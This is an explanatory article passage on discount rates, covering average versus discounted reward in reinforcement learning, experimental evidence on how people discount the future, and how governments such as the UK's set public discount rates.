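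With a discount factor γ, the owner of a worn machine should overhaul it if (3 + 10γ)/(1 − γ²) is at least 6/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.75. The last column of the table shows the discounted value of overhauling multiplied by 1 − γ, which is the equivalent yearly income.

| γ | Value of running on | Value of overhauling | Overhauling, as yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 10.7 | 5.33 |
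| 0.75 | 24 | 24 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 63.2 | 6.32 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 648.2 | 6.48 |

As γ approaches 1, the yearly income approaches the average of 6.5. The statistician David Blackwell used this connection in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) to treat the problem without discounting as the limit of problems with γ below 1. A policy is now called Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ between some critical value and 1. In the workshop, the critical value is 0.75 and the policy is to overhaul. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, such a policy always exists and also has the highest long-run average. With infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not have the best long-run average cost, and Flynn (1974) gave an example in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*.

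Blackwell's test also corrects a weakness of long-run averages, which is that no finite delay affects them. An owner who leaves the workshop idle for fifty years and then starts overhauling still averages 6.5. That is a serious defect if the payoffs are the wellbeing of successive generations. At any γ below 1, the idle years reduce the total, so the plan fails Blackwell's test.

In practice, nobody knows the critical value until they have studied the problem. It depends on how long actions take to have their effects, and it can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, γ = 0.999 is too low to favor a reward of 2 in 700 steps over a reward of 1 now.

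Averages also make the calculation harder. To find the best average in the workshop, a planner subtracts 6.5 from each year's earnings and compares the states by what remains. A fresh machine is worth 3.5 more than a worn one. Values of 3.5 and 0 satisfy the equations, but so do 103.5 and 100, because only the difference between them matters. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main technical obstacle to learning from averages. The update is no longer a contraction under any measure of the gap between two guesses. Games are also harder without discounting, but Mertens and Neyman proved in the early 1980s, in *Stochastic games have a value*, that Shapley's two-player games still have a well-defined value when they never end and nobody discounts, provided that the states and actions are finite in number.

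### Discounting to make learning easier

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a policy by trial and error. Most of these programs maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and developers often choose the discount factor γ based on how well the program learns with it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that γ should ideally come from the task, but notes that programs built on neural networks usually learn much more stably with a γ below 1, even when the task involves no discounting.

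Recent experiments show the same tension. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a network learned to adjust a search algorithm's settings while the algorithm ran. Larger discount factors let the network plan further ahead, but its learning became less stable. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), programs had to learn without being reset to a starting position at fixed intervals. A γ close to 1 reduced performance in some tasks, even after the researchers subtracted the average reward at each step to keep the totals small.

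The best discount factor, γ, depends on the task. GRPO, a method for training language models, typically gives one reward at the end of an answer, so it makes sense to credit every step equally by setting γ to 1. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) tested GRPO on simulated control problems and found that its ability to learn with a high γ depended mainly on whether an attempt could end early.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raised the best-known objection to this practice in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They were mainly concerned with tasks that never end and have too many states for a program to store a separate choice for each. A network that drives a car, for example, must use the same limited set of numbers for motorways and for towns, and one version may be better on motorways and another in towns. A policy is usually called optimal if it has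 the highest discounted value from every state, but there may be no such policy among those the network can represent.

One could instead combine the values of all states into a single score. Scoring a policy by its value from the starting state gives too much importance to the beginning of a process that never ends. It is more natural to weight each state by how often the policy visits it, but then γ no longer affects how the policies rank. In the workshop, a machine that is overhauled whenever it is worn spends half its years in each state, so at γ = 0.9 the score for overhauling is the average of 66.8 and 63.2, or 65. This is 6.5/(1 − γ), the long-run average times a constant. Running the worn machine scores 60, or 6/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 the scores are 13 and 12, so overhauling still scores higher. But an owner with a worn machine who chooses the action with the highest discounted value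 at γ = 0.5 will run it for ever. Most learning programs choose actions this way, so γ changes the problem they solve. In the paper's example, a program repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps, and takes the smaller reward if γ is low.

Naik and colleagues accept that a γ above the critical value would give the right policy, but developers don't know that value, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. They conclude that programs in continuing tasks should maximise average reward. A developer can reply that a shortsighted policy that a program learns reliably may collect more reward than a farsighted one it fails to learn. This is a good reason to use a low γ in training, provided the developer then judges the result by the undiscounted reward.

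Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether any single γ can express what people want. He imagines someone who will walk along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and who can jump down but never climb back up. Staying on the high path has a value of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. He also assigns values that don't look irrational to several routes that include jumps. But if the paths are the only three states, no fixed γ fits all the values. At γ = 0.9, rewards chosen to match the high path and the routes with jumps would imply a value of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order.

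Pitis then lists seven axioms of rational planning. One of them, like stationarity in Koopmans's theorem, requires preferences over plans to agree before and after a step. The axioms imply a factor that can vary with the state and action, and even exceed 1 for a while, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Koopmans's streams of consumption have no states or actions, so his factor can't vary in this way. Pitis also proves that for any preferences that satisfy his axioms, there is a set of rewards with a fixed γ below 1 that gives the best policy its true value. The values of inferior policies can still be wrong, which matters to researchers who try to infer what people want from their imperfect choices. *AdaGamma* (2026) continues this line of work with a discount factor that depends on the state.

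Other researchers have worked on average reward. The first algorithm to learn from it was R-learning, which Schwartz published in 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that R-learning subtracts its estimate of the average from every reward, which stops its stored values from growing without limit. It also extends the approach to tasks in which some actions take longer than others. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to programs that learn the whole range of possible rewards, not just the expected amount. The survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant progress in proving how much data such methods need, but describes many basic statistical questions as open.

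Minimizing average cost can also lead to a bad plan. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that has to reach a goal repeatedly, starting afresh each time. If it can circle somewhere at almost no cost per step, the policy with the lowest average cost is to circle there for ever. A bonus for arriving can fix this, but if the bonus is too large, the robot will choose a shorter, higher-cost route to collect it more often. For a task with a clear end, they prefer to add up the true cost of each step until the robot arrives, which gives a finite total without a discount factor.

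## Do people discount at a constant rate?

Researchers have to infer a person's γ, if there is one, from their choices, whereas an engineer can set the γ in a planning program to any value. Since the 1980s, experiments have repeatedly shown that a constant γ describes people's choices badly. Researchers still disagree about how much of the misfit comes from people's attitudes to time and how much from the way experimenters measure those attitudes.

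### Rates that fall with the wait

Richard Thaler (1981) asked people how much money they would need after a month, a year or ten years to match $15 now. Frederick and colleagues give the median answers and calculate the corresponding yearly discount rates with continuous compounding.

| Wait | Median answer | Yearly rate over the whole wait | Yearly rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
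| One month | $20 | 345% | 345% |
| One year | $50 | 120% | 100% |
| Ten years | $100 | 19% | 7.7% |

Someone who treats $50 in a year as equal to $15 now has a yearly discount factor γ of 0.3, if utility is proportional to money. If that factor were constant, the person would need about $2.5 million in ten years, not $100, to match $15 now.

The answers do not strictly rule out a constant factor, because they involve different sums and utility may not rise in proportion to money. The answers fit a γ of 0.9 if $50 brings 1.11 times as much utility as $15 and $100 brings 2.87 times as much. But going from $50 to $100 would then add 16 times as much utility as going from $15 to $50, which is hard to believe.

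Frederick and colleagues also found that studies covering longer periods tended to find lower discount rates, but the trend disappeared when they excluded studies covering a year or less. The evidence for falling rates therefore comes mostly from short delays.

### Rates that depend on the question

People discount larger sums at lower rates. Thaler's respondents needed $60 in a year to match $15 now, $350 to match $250, and $4,000 to match $3,000, which imply rates of 139%, 34% and 29%. The answer for $15 also depends on which other waits people are asked about. Collins reports in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that the median for one year was $60 when the other waits were three months and three years, but $50 when they were one month and ten years.

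People also discount losses less than gains. When Thaler asked people how much more they would pay to postpone a traffic fine, the implied rates were much lower than for money they would receive. In several other studies, many people preferred to take a loss immediately rather than later, which implies a negative discount rate.

People's discount rates also depend on when they expect to receive something. In a 1988 experiment by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while those who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. In another study, most people preferred a job with rising wages to an otherwise identical one with flat or falling wages, even though they could save early pay to spend later.

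Discount rates can even rise with delay. Shane Frederick asked 228 people to imagine a job with good days and bad days. On average, they valued 20 extra good days this year as much as 21 next year or 40 in five years, which implies a discount rate of 5% a year over one year and 15% a year over five.

### Two formulas that allow reversals

A cleaner test of whether people discount at a constant rate is to offer them the same two sums, the same time apart, at different dates. Someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Experimenters have seen such reversals in people and in pigeons. Exponential discounting can't explain them, whatever the utility function, because postponing both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by the same factor.

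Psychologists often describe such choices with the hyperbolic formula, in which a sum x due after a delay t is worth

x/(1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. This is the simple-interest rule that would lose a bank money. Economists more often use a present-bias formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson developed in 1997:

u(x_0) + β·(γ·u(x_1) + γ²·u(x_2) + …)

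A β below 1 reduces the weight of all future outcomes by the same proportion. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting.

The table shows what $100 on one date and $110 a week later are worth today, assuming that utility is proportional to money.

| Formula (t in weeks) | $100 now | $110 in one week | $100 in four weeks | $110 in five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 99.0 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
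| Hyperbolic, k = 0.12 | 100 | 98.2 | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| Present bias, β = 0.9, γ = 0.995 | 100 | 98.5 | 88.2 | 96.5 |

The exponential discounter takes the $100 in both cases. The other two take the $100 now but would wait for the $110 if both payments were a month further away. Under the hyperbolic formula, the first week of delay removes 10.7% of a payoff's value, and the fifth removes 7.5% of what remains. Under the present-bias formula, the first week removes 10.5%, and each later week removes 0.5% of what remains.

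The hyperbolic formula also fits Thaler's medians poorly. It needs a k of 4 a year to match the one-month answer but 0.57 to match the ten-year answer. In 1992 Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed a version with a second parameter that lets the rate fall faster.

In most of these experiments, people answer questions about both pairs of dates on the same day. In Halevy's terms, their answers violate stationarity, but they do not show whether the same person would change their mind after the month had passed.

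### Tokens, work and meals

Early experiments could make people look more impatient than they are, because analysts assumed that utility was proportional to money and because a later payment was often less certain or less convenient than an immediate one. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, dealt with both problems. Each of 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, divided 45 budgets of 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date. In one budget, a token was worth 16 cents on the earlier date and 20 cents on the later one.

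Andreoni and Sprenger had students divide tokens between two payment dates. The earlier date was the same day, a week later or five weeks later, and the later date followed after 35, 70 or 98 days. They estimated how the students' utility rose with money from their responses to the interest rate, and the discount factor γ from their responses to the delay. Any extra tokens students put on the earlier date when it was the same day would indicate present bias. All payments, including same-day ones, were personal checks delivered to the students' campus mailboxes, and everyone received two checks whatever they chose. The estimated yearly discount rate was 30%, and β was 1.004, where 1 means no present bias, so the students showed none.

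The result may not apply to rewards that people enjoy at once. The same-day checks arrived some hours after the choice, and money is useful mainly for what people later do with it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress that present bias concerns the timing of pleasure and effort. A person who keeps putting off the effort of arranging a better retirement plan gets the extra money later, so present bias about effort can delay income.

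*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) tested dynamic inconsistency with real work and with money. Other researchers adopted the method, and *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. The average β was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort.

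Suppose someone with a β of 0.88 and no other discounting has to divide 20 tedious tasks between two days, and the burden of a day's work rises with the square of the number of tasks. In advance, they plan to do ten tasks each day. When the first day comes, they do about nine and leave eleven for the second.

The effort figure comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies, and Imai and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to report results showing present bias. Two methods of correcting for this give a β for effort of 0.90 and 0.93, while a third gives 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. In the version published in 2021, the gap between money and other rewards also weakens after correction. Among the money studies, those that paid the "immediate" reward by the end of the session found more present bias than those that paid it later the same day, so Andreoni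 and Sprenger's delay of a few hours may have reduced the present bias they measured.

Cerrone and colleagues (2026) still describe present bias as robust for effort and often small or insignificant for money. But Cheung and colleagues (2020) found strong present bias for both food and money among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. They suggest that other recent studies may have missed it because the participants in those studies were better off and had fewer problems with self-control.

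Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to make hypothetical choices about money. They offered about a tenth of a month's typical household income now or 10% more in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States), and then changed the amounts and dates. Of the participants, 54% showed at least one departure from consistent discounting. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, at 40%. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in people's overall discounting scores.

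The other 46% did not necessarily discount exponentially. Someone who always takes the money now makes consistent choices whether or not they discount at a constant rate. Ruggeri and colleagues also found that high inflation was associated with stronger discounting of gains but fewer anomalies of most kinds. If prices rise by 50% a year, it is sensible to take the money now rather than wait a year for 10% more, whatever one's attitude to time.

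### Waiting or arithmetic

Falling rates may also come from the way people judge intervals. In 2001 Daniel Read compared a wait of 24 months with the three eight-month waits that make it up. The rates for the three shorter waits were roughly equal, with no sign of a fall over time. But people discounted more in total when Read divided the period into parts. Suppose they reduce a payoff by 20% for each eight-month wait. Three such waits would leave 51% of its value, but if asked about all 24 months at once, the same people might value it at 60%. Read called this subadditive discounting. It can explain Thaler's falling rates, since each of his questions starts from the present and covers a longer interval than the last. It cannot by itself explain reversals in which the gap between the two payments is the same in both choices.

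Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, suggest that people make mistakes because valuing a delayed payment is hard. To test this, they removed the delay by asking participants to value $50 that would shrink by 4% twelve times and be paid immediately, rather than $50 due in 12 months. The correct value is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, and anyone who gives a different value loses money on average.

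Enke and colleagues had 500 people do both kinds of task. In the tasks without delay, people undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. The implied yearly rate fell as the number of times a payment shrank rose, 86% as steeply as it fell with longer real delays. Fitting the present-bias formula to the tasks without delay gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias. People's valuations in the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.34, which is high for this field but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

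Two further tests support the same explanation. Enke and colleagues had 645 people choose between dated payments and another 500 choose between dated food vouchers. The hyperbolic pattern was much stronger when people doubted their answers or answered a repeated question differently. When they did neither, discount rates fell only a tenth as much. The pattern also became stronger when the amounts or dates were written as sums participants had to work out.

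Enke and colleagues also found a small effect that they treat as genuine present bias, not a result of complexity. When both payments were several months further away but the gap between them was the same, the implied yearly discount rate was three to four percentage points lower. The effect was no larger among people who doubted their answers, and it did not appear in the tasks without delay.

### People who can borrow and save

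Fisher's separation result also limits what money experiments can show about impatience. One of Andreoni and Sprenger's budgets amounted to $19 the same day or $20 five weeks later, a return of 65% a year. A student who had savings, or could borrow at less than that rate, should choose the $20 even if they want to spend money that evening. Of the 45 budgets, 44 paid at least 20% a year. A student with money in an ordinary savings account should have put every token on the later date in all 44, and would have revealed nothing about their impatience by doing so. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that present bias over money should be surprising in people with even modest access to cash.

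But many people do not reason this way. Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams told participants about outside interest rates and explained how to profit from them, which made them only slightly more patient. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger checked participants' credit reports and found that limits on borrowing were generally unrelated to their choices. People seem to judge an experimenter's offer largely in isolation from their other finances.

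Choices over money are therefore poor evidence of how much people discount wellbeing. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues agree in a review that these choices depend partly on factors other than time preference. They still help predict behaviour, though. Enke and colleagues cite studies in which measures based on these choices predict saving, income, exercise and investment in education.

### Whether a poor description can be a good rule

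Cutting $50 by 4% twelve times leaves $30.64, even if nobody works it out correctly. Likewise, an investor who misjudges compound interest still does best to choose the project with the highest NPV, provided they can borrow and lend freely. For such choices, evidence that people make mistakes is a reason to teach them the formula or do the calculation for them. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

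Choices about one's own wellbeing have no such answer to check against. Frederick and colleagues note that people generally do not regard departures from a constant rate as errors or as violations of a principle they ought to uphold. Someone who pays a fine early to stop worrying about it may be making a good decision, and an adviser should include the worry in the payoffs before applying any discount factor. The person who planned ten tasks and does nine is a harder case, because they chose both the plan and the change. Experiments can show how often this happens, but whether the earlier plan should prevail depends on arguments such as Strotz's about consistency.

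Derek Parfit argued that people may reasonably care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. Frederick found no relation between how much people expected to change and how steeply they discounted money. This does not refute Parfit, because his claim was about what is rational, and because discount rates for money are a doubtful measure of how much people care about their future selves.

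The experiments also don't give governments an obvious rate to use. Thaler's medians alone imply rates from 7.7% to 345%, and Frederick and colleagues found that estimates from later studies did not converge.

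## Should markets or moral argument set the public rate?

Experiments don't provide a rate for public projects, so officials have to take one from financial markets or build one from judgements about wellbeing. In UK documents, a market-based rate is called the social opportunity cost and a welfare-based rate is called the social time preference rate. Over a century, the choice between them can determine whether a government should act on a problem at all.

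### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics recommended deep, early cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, using his own model of the climate and the world economy, recommended modest cuts that would deepen over several decades. Both used the Ramsey rule, but with different inputs.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 2 |
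| Growth of consumption per person, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate, δ + ηg | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Weight of a loss in 100 years | 0.25 | 0.005 |

Stern's rate justifies spending up to about 250 million today to prevent a loss of 1 billion a century from now, while Nordhaus's rate justifies less than 5 million. When Nordhaus put Stern's δ and η into his own model, the optimal carbon price rose about tenfold.

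The public argument was mostly about δ, but η and g account for more of the gap. If Nordhaus had adopted only Stern's δ, his rate would have fallen only to 4.1%, and a loss in 100 years would have had a weight of 0.018. If he had instead adopted Stern's η and g but kept his own δ, the rate would have been 2.8% and the weight 0.063.

Stern's δ covers only the risk of extinction. He thought an η of 1 fitted some of the evidence on how people behave. His g came from a long-run projection that left out climate damage. He used a rate below 1.4% in the model's worst cases of warming, because growth was slower there. He rejected market returns as a guide to the rate because the people whom climate change will hurt most take no part in today's markets, and because someone saving for their own retirement isn't deciding what a society owes to later generations.

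Nordhaus read the Ramsey rule as a description of behaviour as well as ethics, because in an economy where people save as much as they want to, the return on capital should settle at δ + ηg. He put that return at about 5.5% and chose δ and η together to match it. He objected that if an economist picks both from moral argument, the savers in the model behave unlike real ones. He also argued against climate projects that return only 1.4%, because the same money could earn more elsewhere. To show that a low δ alone did not determine the policy, he ran a version with Stern's δ of 0.1% and an η of about 3, which again matched the market return. The recommended policy was close to his original one.

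Nordhaus also tested Stern's inputs on an imaginary case in which scientists discover a flaw in the climate system that will cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, with Stern's inputs, people should be willing to give up more than half of one year's world consumption today to remove the flaw. With his own inputs, removing it is worth about a thirty-thousandth of a year's consumption. Stern's figure looks extravagant mainly because the loss never ends. With η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, half of the total comes from losses after about 2890. The example is therefore at least as much about how to treat endless losses as about the right rate for the next century.

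Nordhaus's appeal to the market also has a weakness, because the market offers more than one rate. His 5.5% was a return on capital in general, which includes a reward for risk. Inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little over 2% at the time. The better comparison depends on whether cutting emissions would bring the largest benefits in rich futures or poor ones. A fast-growing economy emits more and has more to lose, which would make the benefits largest in rich futures, like the returns on company shares, and favor the higher rate. But if the worst warming would itself make people poor, cutting emissions is closer to buying insurance, and a rate below even the bond yield could be right.

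### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting which risk-free rate governments should use for long-term projects. The median answer was 2%, the mean was 2.3%, and answers ranged from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. By these answers, both Stern's 1.4% and a bond yield of 2% were reasonable, but 5.5% was not, at least for a safe project.

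The economists agreed much less about the inputs. Their median δ was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the most common answer was zero. The mean η was 1.35 and the mean growth forecast was 1.7%. Under the Ramsey rule, these three means give 3.4%, a full percentage point above the mean rate the economists recommended. Most respondents did not recommend the rate that their own inputs implied, and many considered factors that the simple rule leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth or the scarcity of natural goods. On average, they thought governments should give about 60% of the weight to moral considerations and 40% to market evidence, and few saw it as a choice between the two.

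Critics said that economists had no special authority on a moral question, so Nesje and the same colleagues put similar questions to philosophers. They published the comparison in 2023 as *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The two professions supported similar rates overall, and so similar climate policies, but their reasoning differed. This is some evidence that a rate near 2% doesn't depend on the habits of one profession. It's weaker evidence that the rate is right, since the median can be 2% even when the people on either side of it hold incompatible views.

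### How the UK arrived at 3%

The UK has set its rate both ways. Its Treasury set a rate of 8% for nationalised industries in 1967, to match the return on low-risk private projects, and raised it to 10% in 1969. Freeman and Groom report that by 1980 officials thought the right rate was 5%, but that departments generally used 7% to offset their habit of overestimating benefits. The Treasury dropped that allowance in 1982. According to HM Treasury, the Green Book moved from a market-based to a welfare-based rate in 2003.

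That rate was 3.5%, made up of a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1 multiplied by growth of 2%, and 1% for what the Treasury called catastrophic risk. The growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. By the 2020s it was too high, and some departments were forecasting a project's benefits with lower growth than the Treasury used to discount them. In December 2025 the government appointed Freeman and Groom to review the rate, and they reported in June 2026. The table shows their new calculation, with the range they consider plausible for each input in the third column.

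| | Old value | Plausible range | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Growth, g | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −1% to 0% | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate from the formula | 2.5% | | 1.875% |
| Risk-free rate recommended | 2.5% | | 2% |
| Premium for risk | 1% | | 1% |
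| Total | 3.5% | | 3% |

They left δ unchanged because good evidence on it is scarce and some experts think it should be zero. The growth figure is close to UK growth over the last 50 years and to official long-term forecasts. They raised η because recent British estimates run from 1 to 1.5, and because the Green Book already used 1.3 when comparing rich and poor people alive today. They now recommend 1.25 for both that comparison and discounting. The adjustment for disasters is new. Extra money would be unusually valuable to people made poor by a war or a very deep recession, which is a reason to save more beforehand and so to use a lower discount rate.

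Lower growth explains the whole cut. With η still at 1, reducing g from 2% to 1.5% lowers the rate by 0.5 percentage points. The other changes cancel out, because the higher η adds 0.375 points, the disaster adjustment removes 0.5, and rounding 1.875% up to 2% adds 0.125. A reviewer who had updated only the growth figure would also have recommended 3%.

The formula gives a rate of 0% if every input takes its lowest plausible value and 3.1% if every input takes its highest. A benefit due in 100 years keeps its full value at 0% but less than a twentieth of it at 3.1%. Freeman and Groom accept that the formula cannot settle which rate to use, and warn against taking it too literally. They treat it as a simplified model of what a government wants for its citizens, so they checked the result against other evidence.

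Government bond yields were the main check on the 2% rate. In June 2026 the Bank of England put inflation-protected yields at 1.7% for ten years, 2.2% for twenty and thirty years, and 2.0% for forty. Guidance from other governments was also broadly consistent with 2%.

Freeman and Groom's last check was their own survey, which opened in January 2026. Anyone could take part, but they publicised it mainly to academics, through social media, professional societies and about 70 emails to university departments. Most of the 109 respondents favoured a welfare-based rate, and they tended to think an η of 1 was too low. Many expected growth to fall from about 1.5% to 1% over the next century, and suggested a risk premium close to 1%. A welfare-based rate might be supposed to reflect the preferences of the British public, but people who chose to answer a technical questionnaire cannot be taken to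 represent that public. Freeman and Groom also met 20 academic experts, including Kelleher, in seven online panels, and government departments answered the survey separately. Outside bodies also sent in their views, and CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommended keeping the welfare-based method.

### The disagreement over risk

The two methods agree only about safe projects. For a project with ordinary risks, they are still well apart.

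The old 1% covered the chances that humanity goes extinct, that individuals die before they benefit and that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom keep the figure but use it to compensate for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to be large when the economy is doing well and small when it isn't. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom, when an extra pound matters less. Under the older Arrow–Lind theorem, governments can ignore such risk because they spread it over so many projects and taxpayers. Freeman and Groom find this hard to defend on recent evidence, since spreading a risk across a country doesn't help if everyone becomes poorer at once.

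Different methods support different premiums. A welfare model that includes rare disasters supports about 0.5%, while market evidence supports 1.9%. The market estimate starts from the roughly 5 points that shares earn above safe bonds. It is then reduced because a typical public project is a little under half as sensitive to the economy as shares are, and because the government faces fewer taxes and other frictions than a private investor. Survey answers were near 1%, and other governments mostly used between 0% and 2%. The recommended 1% is a compromise among these figures.

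Adding each method's premium to its own risk-free rate gives about 2.4% for the welfare method and about 3.9% for the market method. At those rates, a benefit in 100 years has a weight of 0.096 under the welfare method, more than four times its weight of 0.022 under the market method. The government's choice of method therefore still matters, though much less than it did in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

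Freeman and Groom recommend a premium of −0.5%, and so a rate of 1.5%, for a few projects that pay off mainly in bad times, such as preparations for a pandemic or defences against a very large terrorist attack. This applies the insurance argument from the climate debate. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate.

### What the Treasury did

The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the rate from 3.5% to 3% (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget on 28 October. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They agreed to review the rate every five years. Since growth accounts for all of this year's cut, a change in the growth forecast could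 well move the rate again.

The Treasury presented the lower rate as a way to assess transport, housing and social infrastructure more fairly. The lower rate will help projects with distant benefits, but it won't increase the money available. Ministers set fixed departmental budgets separately, so Freeman and Groom call a change in the rate a "zero sum game" in which any project that gains displaces another.

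Suppose a department has £100 million and two projects that each cost all of it. Road repairs would bring benefits of £14 million a year for ten years, while a tram line would bring £6.2 million a year for thirty.

| | NPV at 3.5% | NPV at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Road repairs | £16 million | £19 million |
| Tram line | £14 million | £22 million |

Both projects are worth doing at either rate, but the department can afford only one. Cutting the rate changes which one it should choose. People who would have used the better roads in the next ten years lose out, and we can't tell from the rate cut whether they are richer or poorer than the tram's passengers.

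Political pressure for the review came partly from complaints that the Green Book was unfair to regions outside London and the south-east. Freeman and Groom recommend against using the discount rate to correct this. They suggest that analysts instead give benefits in poorer places more weight before discounting them. They also don't recommend a special rate for projects large enough to transform a region's economy, because they don't think any standard rate suits such projects.

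### The United States and other countries

American rates have depended more on politics. The 2003 federal guidance, Circular A-4, based its 3% rate on what ten-year government bonds had paid, after inflation, over the previous 30 years. Its 7% rate was an estimate of the pretax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration repeated the bond calculation with the latest 30 years of data and got 2%. It also dropped the 7% rate and asked agencies to use a shadow price where a rule displaces private investment. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw the new version and restore the 2003 one.

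At the 2% rate in the 2023 guidance, a regulation that would prevent $1 billion of damage in 50 years justified costs of up to $372 million today. The restored 2003 rates justify $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. Neither the 2023 change nor its reversal involved a new argument about future generations. Both versions took their lower rate from bond yields, but the 3% rate is based on yields from before 2003, so anyone who strictly favored market rates should have preferred 2% at the time.

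Official rates elsewhere are often built in two parts, like the UK's. They are not always built from similar parts.

| Country and year | Risk-free rate | Premium for a typical project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2020 | −1% | 3.25% | 2.25% |
| France, 2021 | 1.2% | 2% | 3.2% |
| UK, 2026 | 2% | 1% | 3% |

In 2024, New Zealand's Treasury adopted both approaches. It told agencies to discount non-commercial projects, such as most social spending, at 2% and commercial ones at 8%. The first rate reflects how society values the future, and the second reflects market returns. This split is hard to reconcile with Freeman and Groom's principle that only a project's length and risk should affect its rate, unless commercial projects are risky enough to explain the gap.

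### Agreement near 2%

By 2026 several methods were giving similar rates for safe projects. The British formula gives just under 2%, British bonds pay about 2%, the median expert recommended 2%, and the American bond calculation of 2023 also gave 2%. When a government is deciding whether to build a bridge, an official who trusts markets and one who trusts moral argument can therefore use the same risk-free rate this year, and spend their time estimating the size of the benefits rather than debating the rate.

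However, the methods are less independent than they look. Freeman, Groom and Nesje helped to run the 2018 survey, and Freeman and Groom then used surveys and foreign guidance to check their own formula. Experts know what bonds pay, and on average they deliberately gave those returns some weight. The formula's inputs also have wide ranges, and a result half a percentage point higher or lower would have surprised few people.

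The agreement is also recent. Inflation-protected British government bonds had negative yields for most of the decade before 2022, while the Treasury's risk-free rate stayed at 2.5%. A government committed to market rates would have cut its rate. Freeman and Groom attribute the negative yields to special conditions, including the Bank of England's large bond purchases. They take any lasting gap between yields and the welfare-based rate as a sign that growth forecasts may be out of date, and would call for an early review if yields stayed below zero. That is a sensible use of market evidence, but it requires officials to judge whether the market or their own model is wrong each time the two differ.

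People can also agree on a discount rate while disagreeing about how much future wellbeing matters. Suppose one planner gives all generations equal weight and has an η of 1.33, while another has a δ of 2% and an η of 0, so she discounts for delay regardless of how rich the recipients are. With growth of 1.5%, both discount money at 2%. If growth falls to 1%, as many respondents to the British survey expect, the first planner's rate drops to 1.33% and the second's stays at 2%. A benefit in 100 years then has a weight of 0.27 for the first planner and 0.14 for the second. If the economy stopped growing, the first planner's rate would fall to zero.

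## Should the rate stay constant over centuries?

Nobody knows whether growth will slow over the next century, so a planner whose discount rate depends on growth can't know which rate suits a benefit due in 2126. Uncertainty about a constant rate has the same effect as a rate that falls with time, so applying the middle of the plausible range to every year greatly undervalues distant benefits.

### Why doubt lowers the rate

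Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal chance, and will never change. With continuous compounding, a unit due in 100 years is worth 0.368 today at 1% and 0.007 at 5%, so its expected value is 0.187. That is nearly four times the 0.050 given by the average rate of 3%. The single rate that gives 0.187 is about 1.7%.

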